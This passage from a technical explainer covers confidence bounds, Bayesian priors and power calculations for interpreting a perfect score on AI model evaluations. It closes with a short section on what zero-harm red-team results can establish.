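Brown and colleagues agreed, calling the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and suitable only for people who insist on guaranteed coverage. The journal published their paper with comments from other statisticians, several of whom did want guaranteed coverage. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage and too little as equally bad, and asked whether anyone would prefer a fortune teller who falls short of the advertised accuracy to one who exceeds it. They also pointed out that intervals shorter than Clopper–Pearson but with guaranteed coverage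 already existed. In an example with 25 trials, these were at most 0.025 longer than the shortest of the recommended approximate intervals.

In their reply, Brown and colleagues argued that nearly all statistical models are approximations, so a guarantee of "at least 95%" is rarely worth much in practice. They calculated that the guaranteed intervals could be 8% to 10% longer on average than the approximate ones, a difference they did not consider negligible. But they granted that the binomial distribution is somewhat special, because in some applications one can be confident that it holds very precisely. Random draws from a question generator are an excellent example. Their argument from imperfect models is much stronger for a fixed benchmark, because nobody drew its questions at random.

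The dispute over exact intervals continues. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that methodologists often reject them as too conservative, but many practitioners still use them. Thulin and Zwanzig, in *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests*, later found that with several popular methods for shortening exact intervals, lowering the confidence level does not always make the interval shorter. They showed that Clopper–Pearson is optimal among the exact intervals without this defect.

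Much of this argument does not apply to a perfect score. In that case, the Clopper–Pearson interval is shorter than the Wilson interval for any test of more than 45 questions, so it is not needlessly wide. Average coverage over all possible accuracies also matters little to someone who already has good reason to think the failure rate is below 1%.

### The Wilson limit in one-sided safety claims

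An analyst who wants to claim that a model fails *less* often than some rate needs a one-sided limit, and here the Wilson method can be too optimistic. The one-sided 95% limit uses z = 1.645 in place of 1.96, so after 1,000 correct answers it is

2.706/(1,000 + 2.706) = 0.270%.

The exact bound is 0.299%. A model whose true failure rate is just above the approximate limit of 0.270% answers all 1,000 questions correctly 6.7% of the time, and each time the analyst reports a limit that is too low. This should happen at most 5% of the time, so the method's coverage at this failure rate is 93.3%. A bigger test does not help, because the limit falls as the number of questions grows, and a model just above the new limit still has about a 6.7% chance of a perfect score.

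The size and even the direction of the error depend on the confidence level:

| One-sided confidence level | Wilson limit, n = 1,000 | Exact bound, n = 1,000 | Chance of a perfect run just above the Wilson limit | Chance the method allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.164% | 0.230% | 19.4% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.270% | 0.299% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 97.5% | 0.383% | 0.368% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.538% | 0.459% | 0.5% | 1% |

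At 90% confidence, the Wilson limit is wrong almost twice as often as it should be. Above roughly 97% confidence, it is more cautious than the exact bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval falls in this cautious range, so the problem does not appear when two-sided intervals are compared. An analyst can safely quote 0.383% after a perfect run, but switching to the one-sided version to get a lower figure can understate the upper bound on the error rate.

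The cause is skewness. A normal distribution is symmetric, but when failures are rare, the number of failures in a run cannot go below zero and can occasionally be several times its average. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) gives this as the reason good one-sided intervals can be even harder to construct than two-sided ones. In a two-sided interval, the errors at the two ends partly cancel, as Brown and colleagues say of their recommended intervals in their reply. Safety claims clearly use the limits in a one-sided way, and Brown and colleagues allow that one-sided accuracy may be worth demanding for such uses.

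The shortfall at 95% confidence is modest, and after a perfect run it affects only true rates between 0.270% and 0.299%. It recurs at higher rates. After one failure, the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.447%, and a model that fails slightly more often than this has a 6.2% chance of making at most one mistake in 1,000 answers. The shortfall matters more when planning an evaluation. To support a claim of "below 1%", the Wilson limit requires 268 correct answers in a row, and the exact bound requires 299. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass the shorter test 6.8% of the time and the longer one just under 5% of the time. The Wilson method therefore requires 31 fewer questions because it provides less than the stated 95% confidence.

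Other adjustments do not improve on the exact bound either. Casella suggested a continuity correction to account for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers of failures. It raises the one-sided Wilson limit to 0.363%, which is safe but 21% above the exact bound. The one-sided Agresti–Coull limit, 0.326%, is also safe at this confidence level. The mid-P method, which Agresti and Coull described in their comment as close to a gold standard, gives a limit that is too low. It is a version of Clopper–Pearson that counts only half the probability of the observed result. After a perfect run, the limit is the solution to ½(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is 0.230%. A model that fails slightly more often than this still has almost a 10% chance of a perfect run, so 0.230% is not a true 95% limit, whatever the method's merits on average.

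For a model that fails once in 1,000, the one-sided Wilson limit and the exact bound both have 100% coverage, because even the lowest value either can take is above 0.1%. The usual complaint about exact intervals, that their coverage is higher than it needs to be, therefore does not favour the Wilson limit here. With so few failures to count, no sensible method can bring coverage down to exactly 95% at such a rate. The exact bound is no harder to calculate than the Wilson limit, and its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate.

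One of the intervals Brown and colleagues recommended, the Jeffreys interval, comes from a Bayesian calculation. They found that its upper limit after no failures was too small, which caused a sharp drop in coverage at low failure rates, so they replaced that limit with the Clopper–Pearson limit, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

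## Bayesian estimates after no failures

Bayesian methods such as the Jeffreys interval give the probability that the tested model's failure rate is below some limit, but they require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. After a perfect score, that probability depends heavily on the assumption.

A Bayesian estimate starts with an assumption about the failure rate p, expressed as a probability distribution called the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior's density at each value of p by the probability of the results at that value, then rescales so that the total is 1, which gives the posterior distribution. For n correct answers and no failures, the probability of the results is (1 − p)^n. This is close to 0 at high failure rates, which nearly rules them out, and close to 1 at very low ones.

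### Updating a beta prior

Most analyses use a beta distribution as the prior because it makes the updating easy. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and a mean of a/(a + b). Multiplying by (1 − p)^n changes only the second exponent, so after n trials without a failure

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n).

Any failures would add to *a* in the same way. Winkler and colleagues suggest reading the prior as imaginary earlier data, with *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials.

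The simplest prior is the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 1,000 correct answers, the posterior is Beta(1, 1001), with a mean of 1/1,002, or 0.10%. Under Beta(1, c), the probability that the failure rate p exceeds x is (1 − x)^c, so the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/1001), or 0.2988%.

The exact bound, 0.2991%, comes from the same formula with 1,000 in place of 1,001, so the uniform prior has the same effect on the bound as one extra correct answer. The rule of three for this prior is 3/(n + 1). Winkler and colleagues credit this rule, and the more general 3/(n + b) for a Beta(1, b) prior, to a 1997 paper by Jovanovic and Levy.

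A reader who mistakenly thinks the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the exact bound is nearly right if the uniform prior fairly describes what was known beforehand, but it rarely does. The uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the model fails on more than half of all questions, and only a 0.1% chance that it fails less than once in 1,000. Few people would assign those probabilities to a current model on school arithmetic.

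### Why "uninformative" priors disagree

Statisticians have proposed several priors meant to add as little information as possible. One is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), whose density rises steeply towards both 0 and 1. It assigns a probability of 2.0% to a failure rate below 0.1%, about 20 times as much as the uniform prior does.

| Prior | Mean after 1,000 correct answers | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
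| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.100% | 0.299% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.050% | 0.192% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.010% | 0.058% |

As the prior parameter a approaches zero, both figures do too. With a Beta(0, 0) prior, the posterior puts infinite weight next to zero and is no longer a probability distribution.

The priors give different estimates because the posterior mean is (a + failures)/(a + b + n). With no failures, the numerator is just the prior's a, so halving a halves the estimate. With ten failures in 1,000 questions, the numerators would be 11 for the uniform prior and 10.5 for the Jeffreys prior, and the two 95% limits would differ by only about 4%. A perfect run is almost equally likely under every very low failure rate, so the prior largely determines how the posterior divides its weight among them.

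Winkler and colleagues conclude that such an analysis cannot be considered objective. Tuyl and colleagues nevertheless favour the uniform prior among the uninformative ones. They found that, of the common choices, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with the rule of three. This is a reasonable argument for the uniform prior if the Bayesian limit should also have good coverage. A model that fails slightly more often than the Jeffreys limit of 0.192% still has a 14.6% chance of a perfect run, and the limit would then be below its true failure rate.

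Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, point out that an assessor's "ignorance" can also mean thinking a failure rate as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 as between 0.01 and 0.1, or between 0.001 and 0.01. They consider this closer to how people usually reason about software. But the assessor must decide where the list of ranges stops, and the test results don't help with that decision. If it stops at one failure in a million, 1,000 correct answers give a 95% limit of 0.079%. If it stops at one in a billion, the limit is 0.043%.

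### Using what is already known

Winkler and colleagues recommend replacing uninformative priors with priors based on available knowledge. In the contrast-agent example, where the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, they set the prior mean at 0.15%, the old agent's known risk, and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent was less than five times as risky as the old one. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgements. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%.

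The limit of 0.11% is a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure of 1.8%, partly because of the shape of the fitted curve. With a = 0.042, the prior gives a probability of about 66% to a risk below one in a million, which nobody in the example claimed to believe. A prior with the same mean and a = 1 would give a limit of 0.36%. Winkler and colleagues varied the strength of their prior from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000, and the limit never rose above 0.4%. The figure of 0.11% therefore looks unreliable, but it seems safe to conclude that 1.8% is far too high for anyone who thinks the two agents are similar.

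An analyst can do the same for the 1,000 arithmetic questions. Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two small models on the remora template. An analyst who expects a similar model to do about as well might choose Beta(1, 1999), which has a mean of 0.05% and a 95% upper limit of 0.15%. After 1,000 correct answers, the upper limit falls to 0.10%, which is tighter than the test alone would support. But the prior counts for roughly twice as many questions as the test, and it assumes that the two other models are a good guide to this one.

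### Why the screening case needed an average

In the newborn screening case, a supposedly cautious bound on the false-positive rate made a real disorder look less likely. The Bayesian calculation doesn't use that bound. Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate, based on information about the test and conversations with medical experts. After about 13,000 correct negatives, the posterior was Beta(1, 13999), with a mean of one in 14,000.

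The mean is the right figure here because the question concerns a single baby, and the probability of a false positive on one test is the average of the possible false-positive rates, weighted by how plausible each is. With a prevalence of one in 250,000 and a 99.9% chance that the test detects a real case, using the mean implies that a baby who tests positive has a 5.3% chance of having the disorder, almost three times the 1.8% that follows from the rule of three.

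The answer still depends somewhat on the prior. The uniform prior would have given 4.9% and the Jeffreys prior 9.4%. For a doctor deciding whether to order more tests, any of these estimates is probably more useful than 1.8%.

A point estimate like this doesn't strictly need a prior. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* recommends 2/(5n), which approximates the estimate that minimises the largest expected error. For 1,000 questions it gives 0.04%, a little below the Jeffreys mean.

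### Reporting the likelihood instead

Eddings objected to "the dubious representation of ignorance by probability distributions". His support intervals use only the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed result at each failure rate. For 1,000 correct answers, their upper limits are 0.208% with k = 8 and 0.346% with k = 32. He preferred to publish the whole likelihood curve so that readers could choose their own cut-off. He agreed that decisions require realistic priors.

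Winkler replied in the published exchange that reporting the likelihood was a good idea but did not answer the question people usually have, which is how probable the various failure rates are given the data. Readers can in principle combine the likelihood with their own priors, but many cannot do the calculation or would struggle to choose a prior. He wanted experimenters to commit to a prior, report the posterior, and show how much the conclusions change under other reasonable priors.

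A report of a perfect score can satisfy both readers who want the likelihood and readers who want a posterior. The result "1,000 questions, no failures" determines the whole likelihood curve, (1 − p)^1000, where p is the failure rate. One more line can give the posterior under two or three stated priors.

### Starting with some belief in perfection

The priors used so far spread their probability over a continuous range, so they give zero probability to a model that never fails (p = 0), and that probability stays at zero however many questions the model answers correctly. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, trace the remedy to Jeffreys, who saw more than a century ago that the prior might need to give p = 0 a positive probability.

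Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is perfect on this generator's questions. A perfect model passes the test with certainty. The posterior belief in perfection is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × L),

where L is the chance that an imperfect model answers all 1,000 questions correctly. Everything now depends on how bad the analyst expects an imperfect model to be.

| If the model is imperfect, its failure rate is | Chance of a perfect run (L) | Belief in perfection afterwards |
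|---|---|---|
| anywhere from 0 to 1, uniformly | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| spread evenly over powers of ten, from one in a million to 1 | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| 0.1% | 36.8% | 73.1% |
| 0.01% | 90.5% | 52.5% |

After 1,000 correct answers, an analyst who assumes a uniform prior over the failure rates of imperfect models becomes almost certain that the model is perfect. Many people choose this prior to be cautious, but it puts most of its weight on high failure rates. The test rules those out, which leaves perfection as by far the most likely explanation. An analyst who expects imperfect models to fail once in 10,000 questions learns very little, because such models would usually answer all 1,000 correctly too.

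Bertolino and Strigini (1996) applied this reasoning to conventional software in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, criticising a proposal to treat a confidence level as a measure of trust that a program contains no faults. In their example, 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect, and a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing the tests. The 200 perfect programs pass along with 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones, so a program that has passed "with 95% confidence" has a 29% probability of being perfect.

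They also compared a program from developers known for bad work with a program from the field's leading firm. If both passed the same short series of tests, their confidence levels would be identical, but nobody would trust them equally.

Their general formula uses a program's testability, h, the chance that a single test exposes the program if it is faulty. With a prior belief P in perfection and T successful tests, the posterior belief is

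P / (P + (1 − h)^T × (1 − P)).

If an imperfect system would fail each test with probability h = 0.1%, then 1,000 successful tests raise a 10% prior belief that the system is perfect to 23.2%, while the "confidence" in perfection would be 63.2%. If h is 0.01%, the belief rises only to 10.9%.

The first program is more likely to be perfect, but if it does have a fault, it fails ten times as often. Its expected failure rate is therefore higher, at 0.077% against 0.009% for the second program. Bertolino and Strigini used this effect to argue against advice that developers should design programs to fail more readily when they contain faults. They recommended making faults easier to detect during testing without making failures more common in use, for example by checking a program's internal state.

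Whether a 50% belief in perfection is reasonable depends on the system. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, thought that even 90% could be plausible for a very simple, thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. They considered the probability of perfection negligible for word processors and telephone exchanges. A language model seems a poor candidate because, when it picks its words partly at random, there is usually a tiny chance of a wrong answer, even on questions it handles well. One can still believe that its failure rate is too small to matter. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed how to represent this belief by moving the lump of probability from a failure rate of exactly zero to one close to zero.

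### Predicting the next answers

People who deploy a model usually care less about p than about whether the model will get through the next batch of work. Provided that the new questions come from the same generator, the chance that the next m answers are all correct is the average of (1 − p)^m over the posterior. Under the uniform prior, this works out as

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With m = 1, this is the rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2), which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century while considering whether the sun would rise tomorrow. It gives a 99.9% chance that answer 1,001 is correct. (Laplace added that the probability would be far higher for someone who understood what makes the sun rise, which is the case for an informed prior in one sentence.)

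After 1,000 correct answers, the chance that the next 1,000 are all correct is 50%, and the chance that the next 10,000 are all correct is 9%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern for software that runs continuously. If an observer starts from a form of complete ignorance and sees no failures for some period, they should give even odds that the software will last for another period of the same length. Critical aircraft systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To reach a median time to failure of a billion hours by testing alone, this observer would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without a failure.

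The same formula gives an upper limit on the number of future mistakes. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least one mistake in the next 1,000 answers is about 1/2, the chance of at least two is about 1/4, and the chance keeps halving with each additional mistake. The chance of three or fewer is about 93.75%, just short of 95%, and the chance of four or fewer is about 96.9%. This is why Tuyl and colleagues proposed a "Rule of Four" for the number of events in a future sample of the same size.

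The Jeffreys prior gives higher chances, 71% for another 1,000 correct answers in a row and 30% for another 10,000. Under either prior, the chance approaches zero as the run gets longer, because both priors rule out a failure rate of exactly zero, and any higher rate eventually produces a failure.

The chance of seeing no failures does not fall toward zero with continued use if there is some probability that the system is perfect. Bertolino and Strigini's 1998 paper gives the example of a critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. Even a failure rate of one in a billion trips would leave only a 5% chance of no failures across the fleet. But if we can justify 90% confidence that the system has no relevant faults, the chance of no failures is at least 90%, however long the cars are on the road.

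One objection is that the analyst still has to say how an imperfect system would behave. Strigini and Povyakalo doubted that experts could do this well, since people tend to judge probabilities well only when they get prompt feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. They therefore asked only for the probability that the system is perfect, and looked for the least favourable way to distribute the remaining probability across failure rates. The worst case always puts all of it on a single rate. That rate is neither very high, because the test would have exposed it, nor very low, because it would do little harm later.

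If the prior probability that a system never fails is 50%, then after 1,000 correct answers the probability that the next 1,000 are also correct is at least 82.8%. The probability is lowest when the rest of the prior is placed on a failure rate of 0.088%.

| Further questions | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | 50% perfect, otherwise 0.01% | 50% perfect, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 70.7% | 95.5% | 82.8% |
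| 10,000 | 9.1% | 30.2% | 70.0% | 59.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 52.5% | 50.2% |

The last column is a guarantee only for someone who accepts the 50% prior belief in perfection. In the long run, the prediction depends almost entirely on that number. Strigini and Povyakalo also warn against reusing the worst-case prior for other purposes, because the least favourable failure rate depends on what is being predicted. A single failure would rule out perfection and reduce the guaranteed chance to zero.

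*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to assessors who can give only a probability for each of a few ranges of failure rates. One of its comparisons shows how much the exact shape of a prior can affect the number of successes required. For software to have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly, the uniform prior requires 4,602 earlier successes without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the uniform prior's probabilities for three ranges, split at one in a million and one in 10,000, and assumed the worst case within each range. This raised the requirement to 46,861 successes.

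The increase arises because both priors put 99.99% of the belief on failure rates above one in 10,000 but distribute it differently. The uniform prior spreads it out, mostly over rates that a short test would expose, whereas the worst case puts it all at about one failure in 4,200, which takes tens of thousands of successes to rule out. An assessor who picked the uniform prior for convenience would need only a tenth as much testing, because of an assumption about how belief is spread that they may never have meant to make.

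Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that when the target is far beyond the length of the test, the assessor must more or less believe the conclusion at the outset. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions correctly, and an analyst uses a Beta(1, b) prior for its error rate. The analyst can give the model at least a 90% chance of getting the next 10,000 right only if b is at least 89,000. With b at 89,000, the analyst would have put the chance of 10,000 correct answers in a row at 89.9% before asking the first question.

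## Power calculations against a chosen failure rate

Researchers in many fields defend a result with no failures by calculating how likely the test was to find a problem. This probability depends on a failure rate that the analyst chooses independently of the answers. For 1,000 correct answers, it can exceed 99.9%, which can make the evidence that the model is reliable seem stronger than it is.

### The power of a test that flags any failure

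The power of a test is the probability that it detects a failure rate of a stated size, if that is the true rate. The stated size is the chosen deviation, δ. Suppose the test flags a model that gives at least one wrong answer. A model with failure rate δ gets all n questions right with probability (1 − δ)^n, so the test flags it with probability

power = 1 − (1 − δ)^n.

For 1,000 questions, this gives:

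| Chosen δ | Power | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.3% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 90.5% |

Every row describes the same test, and the analyst can fill in the whole table before asking any questions because power depends only on n and δ. Power is therefore a property of the test rather than the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an example in which sampling more answers to each question lowered the smallest difference evaluators could reliably detect from 13.2% to 7.5% without making the model more accurate.

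### From high power to "reliable"

An analyst who picks δ = 0.5% might argue as follows:

1. If the model failed on 0.5% of questions or more, the test would have had at least a 99% chance of recording a failure.
2. The test recorded no failure.
3. So the model fails on less than 0.5% of questions.
4. So the model is reliable.

The third statement follows from the first two in the usual statistical sense. Failure rates of 0.5% or more would produce a perfect run less than 1% of the time, so the analyst can exclude them at the 99% level. (This doesn't mean that the rate has a 99% probability of being below 0.5%, which would require a prior.)

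The fourth statement also requires that any failure rate below 0.5% be low enough for the intended use, and the test provides no evidence for that. The test has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a model that fails on one question in 1,000. Concluding that the model never fails would be even less justified, since the test has only a 0.1% chance of detecting a model that fails on one question in a million.

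Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) described a similar argument as the common view among biologists, who took a nonsignificant result from a high-powered test as strong support for the null hypothesis (usually, that there is no effect). The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo defends power calculations but agrees that this goes too far. In *How Not to Corrupt Power* (2018), she argues that when a test has high power against some value, a nonsignificant result justifies only the conclusion that the true value is no larger than that.

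Ruling out a failure rate of 0.5% leaves every lower rate open. People can miss this because it is easy to imagine only two possibilities, a model that fails at rate δ and a model that never fails. In veterinary medicine, something close to this can be true. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains how vets certify that a herd or country is free of an infection. They choose a "design prevalence", a level that the infection would reach or exceed if it were present. If they choose it well, ruling out that level rules out the infection. This is plausible because an infection that arrives tends to spread, whereas nothing comparable pushes a model's failure rate up to a minimum level.

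Even for infections, a large δ can make "freedom" easy to prove. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a plan to show that Atauro Island in Timor-Leste was free of African swine fever. With a design prevalence of 10% and an assumed population of 5,000 animals, the survey needed to sample only 29. If 1% of the animals (about 50) had been infected, a survey of this size would have missed the infection roughly three times in four.

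Meletis and colleagues also distinguish power, which is the chance of detecting an infection that is present, from the probability that a herd is free of infection after a negative survey. That probability also depends on how likely infection was before the survey.

### Why the calculation restates the exact bound

The exact one-sided 95% upper bound after a perfect run is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Using this bound as δ gives

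power = 1 − (0.05^(1/n))^n = 1 − 0.05 = 95%.

So the test always has exactly 95% power at the exact 95% upper bound. Power rises with δ, so after a perfect run, saying that the test had at least 95% power to detect δ is the same as saying that δ is at or above that bound. The same holds at other levels. For 1,000 questions, power reaches 99% at δ = 0.459%, the exact 99% upper bound.

A power figure adds nothing to the bound and can hide some of what it shows. The 95% bound for 1,000 correct answers is always 0.299%, but an analyst can truthfully report power of 9.5% or 99.996%, depending on δ. Power of 99.996% sounds better than "the failure rate could be as high as 0.299%", although it establishes only that the rate is below 1%.

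A reader who knows both δ and the power can calculate the number of questions, and from that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect score, but the power alone isn't enough. For example, 99% power against a failure rate of 1% requires 459 questions, and the 95% bound after 459 correct answers is 0.65%.

The analyst can also choose how much power is enough. Researchers planning a study often settle for 80%. With 1,000 questions, the test has 80% power against a failure rate of 0.161%, little more than half the 95% bound. An analyst who excludes that rate because the test was "adequately powered" against it has lowered the confidence level from 95% to 80%.

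Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, checked 178 claims from an AI code-review system and found no errors, a result that could have led to this mistake. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.67%, so the result doesn't support a claim of "under 1%", even though a sample of that size has 83.3% power against a 1% error rate and so meets the 80% standard. Kwon declined to claim "under 1%" and gave a 95% value of about 2.1%. Kwon attributed this value to the rule of three, but 3/178 is 1.7%, and 2.1% is the upper end of a two-sided interval. Kwon didn't treat even 2.1% as a true upper bound, partly because the calculation assumes independent trials.

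An evaluator can avoid picking a flattering δ by plotting the power for every δ. After a perfect run, the power at each δ is 1 minus the likelihood, so this plot contains the same information as the likelihood curve that Eddings wanted experimenters to publish.

### Power computed after the result

The best-known criticism of these calculations is *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001). It lists 19 applied journals that had published articles recommending power calculations for interpreting nonsignificant results. At least two of the journals had a policy of asking authors for such calculations.

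One version that Hoenig and Heisey criticised, "observed power", assumes the true effect equals the one the study found. They showed that this only restates the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. In a simple one-sided test, a result exactly at the significance threshold always has an observed power of 50%, and less significant results have less.

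Observed power is useless for a perfect score. The observed failure rate is zero, so the observed power is 1 − (1 − 0)^n, which is zero for any number of questions n. An analyst who took low observed power as a sign of a weak test would have to call a test weak even if it had a million questions and the model answered them all correctly.

Another version sets a desired power and finds the effect that the test would have detected with that probability. Its advocates treat this "detectable effect size" as an upper bound on the true effect. In Hoenig and Heisey's example, a sample has a mean of 1.4 with a standard error of 1, which is not significantly above zero. The test has 95% power against a true mean of 3.29, so advocates would take 3.29 as the upper bound. The 95% upper confidence bound is lower, at 3.04, because it uses the observed mean. The power calculation uses only the fact that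 the result was not significant, so it would give 3.29 whether the sample mean was 1.4 or −1. Hoenig and Heisey concluded that once an analyst has a confidence interval, "power calculations yield no additional insights".

The zero-failure test doesn't lose this information, because a model can pass only by making no mistakes. The power calculation and the confidence bound therefore give the same figure. They would differ if the test allowed one mistake. That test has 95% power against a failure rate of about 0.47%, so after a perfect run, an analyst relying on power would exclude only rates above that, while the exact bound would still be 0.30%.

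Mayo replied that Hoenig and Heisey had confused ordinary power with observed power, which she calls "shpower", and had wrongly discredited both. In support of using power to interpret results, *Power and Severity with nonsignificant results* (2026), a post on her blog Error Statistics, quotes a 1955 paper by Jerzy Neyman, who helped originate the concept of power. Neyman thought it rash to gain confidence in a hypothesis because a test failed to reject it, if the test had only a small chance of detecting a departure. He added that the situation would have been "radically different" if the power had been above 0.95. By that standard, 1,000 correct answers justify confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but not that it is below 0.01%.

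Mayo prefers "attained power", the probability of a result less favourable to the null hypothesis than the one observed. In the example above, it reaches 95% at the same value as the upper confidence bound, so the two sides disagree more about the justification than about the number.

Her better argument against reporting a single interval is that it treats all the values inside it alike. Failure rates of 0.29% and 0.1% both lie inside the one-sided 95% interval after 1,000 correct answers. But a model with a 0.29% failure rate would get a perfect score only 5.5% of the time, compared with 36.8% for a model with a 0.1% rate. Bounds at several confidence levels would show this difference as well as power calculations do.

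The source of a power calculation's δ matters more than when the calculation is done. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that power calculations made after the data are in are not automatically invalid, since the usual warnings concern those that use the study's own estimate as δ. A δ chosen beforehand can also turn out to be irrelevant. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* gives the example of CLEAR, a kidney-cancer trial planned around a hazard ratio of 0.714 (the rate of cancer progression or death relative to the comparison group). The trial's estimate was 0.39. Readers needed that estimate and its uncertainty, and could get neither from the planned power against 0.714.

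### Fixing the failure rate before the test

Power calculations are the right way to decide how large a test should be. Anthropic recommends using them to choose the number of questions, or to decide that an evaluation has too few questions to be worth running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises evaluators to write down the threshold before seeing the results, so that the results can't influence what counts as success. It also suggests estimating the required sample size from the variance in a pilot study. That doesn't work when the pilot has a perfect score, because the observed variance is zero. The formula for a zero-failure test avoids this problem because it needs only δ.

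If the analyst bases δ on a decision about tolerable risk and fixes it before seeing the result, the test is valid. Thirteen years after *The Abuse of Power*, Heisey helped to set out such a test in *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* (Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues, 2014). The null hypothesis is that the prevalence of a disease is at or above a threshold set by policymakers. Officials reject it, and declare the area disease-free, only if every sampled animal tests negative. They choose a sample large enough that this would rarely happen if the prevalence were at the threshold. Heisey and colleagues point out that this test is equivalent to checking whether the upper confidence bound is below the threshold.

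A developer who decides in advance that 0.3% is the highest tolerable failure rate could ask 998 questions and accept the model only if it answers all of them correctly. A model that fails on 0.3% or more of questions would pass less than 5% of the time.

Reversing the null hypothesis also changes what "power" means. Rejecting the null now means concluding that the model is good enough, so power is the chance that an acceptable model passes. A model that fails on 0.05% of questions, a sixth of the tolerable rate, would pass the 998-question test only 61% of the time. Asking 1,580 questions and allowing one mistake would raise this to 81% while keeping the risk of accepting a model with a 0.3% failure rate below 5%. A developer who considers only 1 − (1 − δ)^n might not notice how often the shorter test rejects good models.

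The rule that any failure counts against the model also gets less sensible as tests get longer. Hoenig and Heisey noticed a similar problem with using power to show that a treatment has no meaningful effect. More precise data made the claim harder to establish, when they should have made it easier. Suppose the highest tolerable failure rate is 1%, and a model fails on average once in 10,000 questions. Its failure rate is a hundredth of the limit, but it would make at least one mistake in 95% of 30,000-question tests. The confidence bound avoids this problem, since three mistakes in 30,000 answers give an upper bound of 0.026%, far below 1%.

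A failure therefore doesn't show that the rate is above δ. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about animal disease. If all tests are negative, officials can conclude that the prevalence is below the chosen threshold, but a positive test doesn't show that the prevalence is above it.

The choice of δ still needs a reason. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, shows how hard this can be. The researchers had no firm evidence of how low prevalence could fall while the virus kept spreading. They judged that the threshold had to be below one in 2,000 because many infections cause no symptoms, and they chose a stricter one because declaring polio eliminated too early would do serious harm. They also tried two less strict thresholds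 to see how much the choice mattered. An AI developer could follow the same procedure, but no choice of δ covers failures on inputs that the question generator never produces.

### Weighing two failure rates against each other

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers safety tests in which none of a model's answers is harmful, and calculates how much such a result should shift belief between two failure rates. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the chance of a perfect run at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate:

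[(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]^n.

A ratio near 1 means that the result does little to distinguish the two rates. For 1,000 correct answers and a lower rate equal to half the higher one, the ratios are:

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio | Shift in odds towards the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.0065 | 154-fold |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.61 | 1.65-fold |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.95 | 1.05-fold |

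So 1,000 correct answers are strong evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, but barely distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. Kaur's example for the middle pair uses the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and gives a ratio of 0.77.

Kaur also links the required ratio to how bad each kind of wrong decision would be. If the two rates are equally likely beforehand and releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the ratio must be 0.01 or lower. The running example meets this standard for 1% against 0.5%. For 0.1% against 0.05%, Kaur calculates that meeting it would take 9,204 trials without a failure.

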